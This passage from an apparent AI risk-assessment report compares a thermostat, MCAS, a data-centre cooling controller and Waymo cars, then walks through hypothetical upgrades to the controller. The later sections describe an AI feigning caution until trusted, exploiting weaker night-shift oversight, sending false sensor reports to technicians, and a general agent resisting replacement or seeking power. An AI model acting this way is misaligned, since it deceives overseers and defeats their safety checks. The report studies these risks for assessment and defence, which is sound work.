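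The controller could, however, learn to avoid human intervention, in a sense, without representing any humans. Suppose operators tend to take over after certain unusual settings, and energy use then rises because the operators' rules are less efficient. Networks trained on those records might score the unusual settings badly, leading the controller to avoid them. In practice this would probably just make the controller more cautious. Engineers can rule it out by leaving periods of manual control out of the training data, and an assessor should ask whether they did.

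The controller's only memory is what it learns through further training. It can get better at using winter weather, but it keeps no retrievable record of what an operator did on a particular day. It doesn't talk to anyone. The 2016 version had slightly more influence over people because it worked by giving them advice.

At worst, a fault could overheat several data centres on the same hot afternoon, because they share a design. Payments, phone services and hospital records might fail together, and people could die. Staff could still return to the ordinary rules that ran the cooling before, and the controller would not interfere.

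Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including continuous monitoring, automatic fallback to those rules and a human override. These suit the hazard, but an assessor should look for causes that could defeat several of them together. For example, a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too low may cause errors in both the networks and the local check. Servers that shut down when their own chips overheat provide a more independent barrier.

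### Driverless cars

A driverless car uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect what is around it. In a typical design, the software predicts where each vehicle and pedestrian may go over the next few seconds, compares possible paths for the car and follows the best one. It repeats this many times every second or two. A separate program plans the route. The car therefore plans its steering and braking a few seconds ahead, and its choice of streets for the whole trip.

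Most of the learning happens at the company, where engineers collect records from the whole fleet, use them to train and test new software, and then install it in the cars. Data from one car at an unusual junction in Phoenix may change how every car in Los Angeles drives some weeks later.

This has worked well on city streets. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance.

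Waymo produced those figures itself, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found that the cars crash less than human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, on a small sample. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so some of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

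### The freeway pause

Those figures don't show how well the cars drive on freeways, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

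On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

It was the second such pause of the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, records that Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes similar cases around San Francisco, where the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo issued a recall, changed the software and gradually brought freeway rides back from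 late July, but the changes evidently weren't enough.

When a Waymo car tries to get round a line of slow patrol cars, its software is much more likely to be treating them as slow traffic than evading the police. An assessor could check by staging the same slow-moving line with patrol cars in half of the trials and ordinary cars in the other half. If the car tries to pass equally often in both, it is failing to recognise a police operation. If it tries to pass the patrol cars more often, it may be evading the police, which would be much stranger. Either way, the fleet stayed off the freeways when Waymo told it to.

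The incidents show how a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. Three people would rarely all miss the same signs, but cars running the same software can, because they share a cause of failure (Step 1).

### Assessing the car

The worst credible harm would come from a faulty or malicious update that reached 5,000 cars at once. If each car killed five people before anyone could stop it, the 25,000 deaths would match the top of ARIA's range for Bhopal. This would be one of the worst industrial disasters in history, but survivors could still park the remaining cars and rewrite the rules. Installing each update on 50 cars first would cut the death toll in this example to 250.

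The car can also communicate with people. Sataua quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who prefers "highly automated" to "autonomous" because remote staff step in when a car has trouble. Asking for help isn't manipulation, but an assessor should check whether engineers reward the software for getting particular answers from those staff. If they did, it might learn to describe a blocked road as clear.

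The answer about breadth is the most likely to change. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) leaves self-driving cars out of scope because they are narrow, and the evidence from the road is consistent with that. Analysts caution that the cars in Waymo's safety data travelled only on urban roads that the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). But Waymo's researchers have also experimented with EMMA, a driving model they built on Google's general model Gemini. An assessor can't tell from a crash rate which kind of model is driving, and so has to ask the developers.

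A car driven by a narrow AI system can be controlled with the methods of road and aviation safety: limits on where it may drive, staged updates, incident reports and a regulator that can withdraw permission. A car built on a general model would also need the tests in Step 6, especially if it kept its own network connection.

### The answers side by side

| Question | Thermostat | MCAS (original) | Cooling controller (2018) | Driverless car |
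|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the harm resist correction? | No | It repeated its commands, but not strategically | No, apart from a possible quirk of training | No |
| 2. What can it affect, and who uses it? | One boiler; the household | The tail of one aircraft; its pilots | Cooling in several data centres; their operators | Whatever is near the car; passengers, remote staff and anyone who controls updates |
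| 3. Does it plan, and how far ahead? | No | No | Yes, about an hour | Yes, a few seconds for driving and one trip for the route |
| 4. What does it remember? | Whether the boiler is on | A timer and its last action | What further training adds | Trip data; new skills arrive through fleet updates |
| 5. Can it manipulate people? | No | No | No | Little opportunity; check its requests for help |
| 6. How general is it? | One rule | One rule | One industrial process | One broad task, unless it uses a general model |
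| 7. What could several do together? | Strain a power grid, if someone controls them remotely | Fail in the same way, each after its own sensor fault | Overheat several sites at once | Make the same mistake across a fleet |
| Worst credible harm | A death at home; a regional blackout if connected | Repeated crashes until regulators act | Severe, temporary loss of online services | Thousands of deaths from one bad update |
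| Methods that fit | Cut-out, alarm, delay on remote commands | Two sensors, limited movement, realistic pilot tests | Local limits, independent cut-outs, manual fallback | Staged updates, limits on roads, incident reports |
| 8. Judgement | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary, while the model stays narrow |

All four systems receive the same judgement in the last row, although they differ greatly in sophistication. Death tolls don't rise with sophistication either. MCAS, whose rule is barely longer than the thermostat's, killed 346 people, while the cooling controller, which plans, has no reported casualties. The legal categories in Step 8 would group the systems in yet another way, because they depend on how people use a system.

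### Changing one thing at a time

The cooling controller already plans, so it is a good starting point for asking what would have to change about a system to change how we assess it. The upgrade described next is hypothetical and untested, and its figures are invented.

**A longer horizon.** Suppose engineers extend the controller's predictions from an hour to a year. Most of the effects would be good. For example, it could avoid wearing out a pump that it will need in August. But Gamble and Gao wrote that Google expected to widen the controller's limits as the technology matured. If the training data include those limits, a year-long planner might predict that cautious settings lead to wider limits. Say that caution uses 2 extra units of energy a week for ten weeks, and that wider limits then save 5 a week for the other 42. The controller would save a net 190 units by behaving cautiously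 until people trust it. With a one-hour horizon, its predictions would include only the extra energy use.

This is close to the pattern that worries Carlsmith, in which a system accepts a temporary sacrifice to gain more freedom of action. But here the model gains only the freedom to run some chillers differently. It still can't represent anything outside the cooling plant, so this remains an ordinary safety risk.

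**Lasting memory.** Next, engineers add a permanent log of the controller's actions and the operators' responses. Suppose an aggressive setting saves 10 units if the operators leave it alone and loses 15 if they override it. The day shift overrides it 60% of the time and the night shift 20%, so on average the setting loses 5 units by day and saves 5 at night. The controller will learn to use the aggressive setting at night.

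The log has made the system adapt to supervision, although it has no representation of supervisors. In Step 1's terms, its failures are no longer independent of the barriers, so an assessor should not treat an incident-free day shift as evidence of how it behaves at night. The worst outcome is still a hot building, and the local control system still enforces its limits, so this too is an ordinary risk, but it needs different tests.

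**A channel to staff.** The controller can now send messages to technicians, and its training rewards whatever saves energy. Suppose technicians usually adjust a sensor downwards when the controller reports that it reads too high. A false report would then make the building appear cooler than it is, so the controller could use less energy. The same report would also mislead the local safety check, which reads that sensor, and so would weaken two barriers that looked separate.

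This is the most serious change so far, because the controller can now influence people to move its limits. Equipment might burn, and somebody could be hurt. But the controller's messages and plans cover only sensors and pumps. It couldn't ask a technician to open a bank account, because its model doesn't include bank accounts. Fixed message templates and a sensor that the controller can't ask anyone to adjust would solve most of the problem.

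**A general agent with network access.** The judgement changes with the last system, in which the company replaces the controller with a general AI agent, tells it to keep cooling costs low indefinitely, and gives it network access so it can order parts and read weather forecasts.

The agent's model of the world can include the servers as computers, not only as sources of heat. It can include the operators, the instruction that might replace the agent, and the value of preventing that. The agent may also be good at hacking, as some general models already are (Step 6). Bengio and colleagues mention projects in which existing agents have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. This agent could meet several of the conditions for takeover in Step 8, whereas the earlier versions plainly failed most of them.

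It is still unknown whether the cooling agent would choose to seek power, or whether people would fail to stop it. METR judged in early 2026 that agents then in use couldn't make a rogue deployment hard to shut down. But the agent's purpose is no longer enough to rule out a takeover, so the operator needs evidence about its abilities, its behaviour and the security of everything it can reach.

### Generality or access?

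The last change combined two changes, adding network access and replacing the controller with a general agent. Network access alone would make very little difference to the original controller, because it can output only cooling settings and cannot use a web browser. A general agent that could output only those settings, within the local limits, would understand a great deal but could do little about it. This arrangement is less secure than it sounds, since people may read the agent's explanations or widen its limits later. Even so, neither change alone shifts the judgement nearly as far as the two together.

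A general agent with network access can keep notes in a file, which gives it lasting memory, and send email, which gives it a channel to staff. Its instruction to keep costs low indefinitely gives it a long horizon. An operator who had refused to make each of these changes to the old controller could introduce all three in an afternoon by installing the new one, probably without anyone describing them as features.

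The order of the changes therefore matters less than whether the last one happens. An operator who wants the agent anyway can apply least privilege, the first principle in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Here, the agent would get a copy of the weather forecast instead of a browser and would submit purchases on a form for a person to approve. The old local controller would stay in place and be able to reject the agent's commands.

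A simulated data centre could test some of this reasoning. Engineers could add the horizon, the log and the messages one at a time, vary how often simulated operators intervene, and see whether the controller starts to favour the night shift or misreport its sensors. The general agent would be harder to study this way because it might recognise the simulation.
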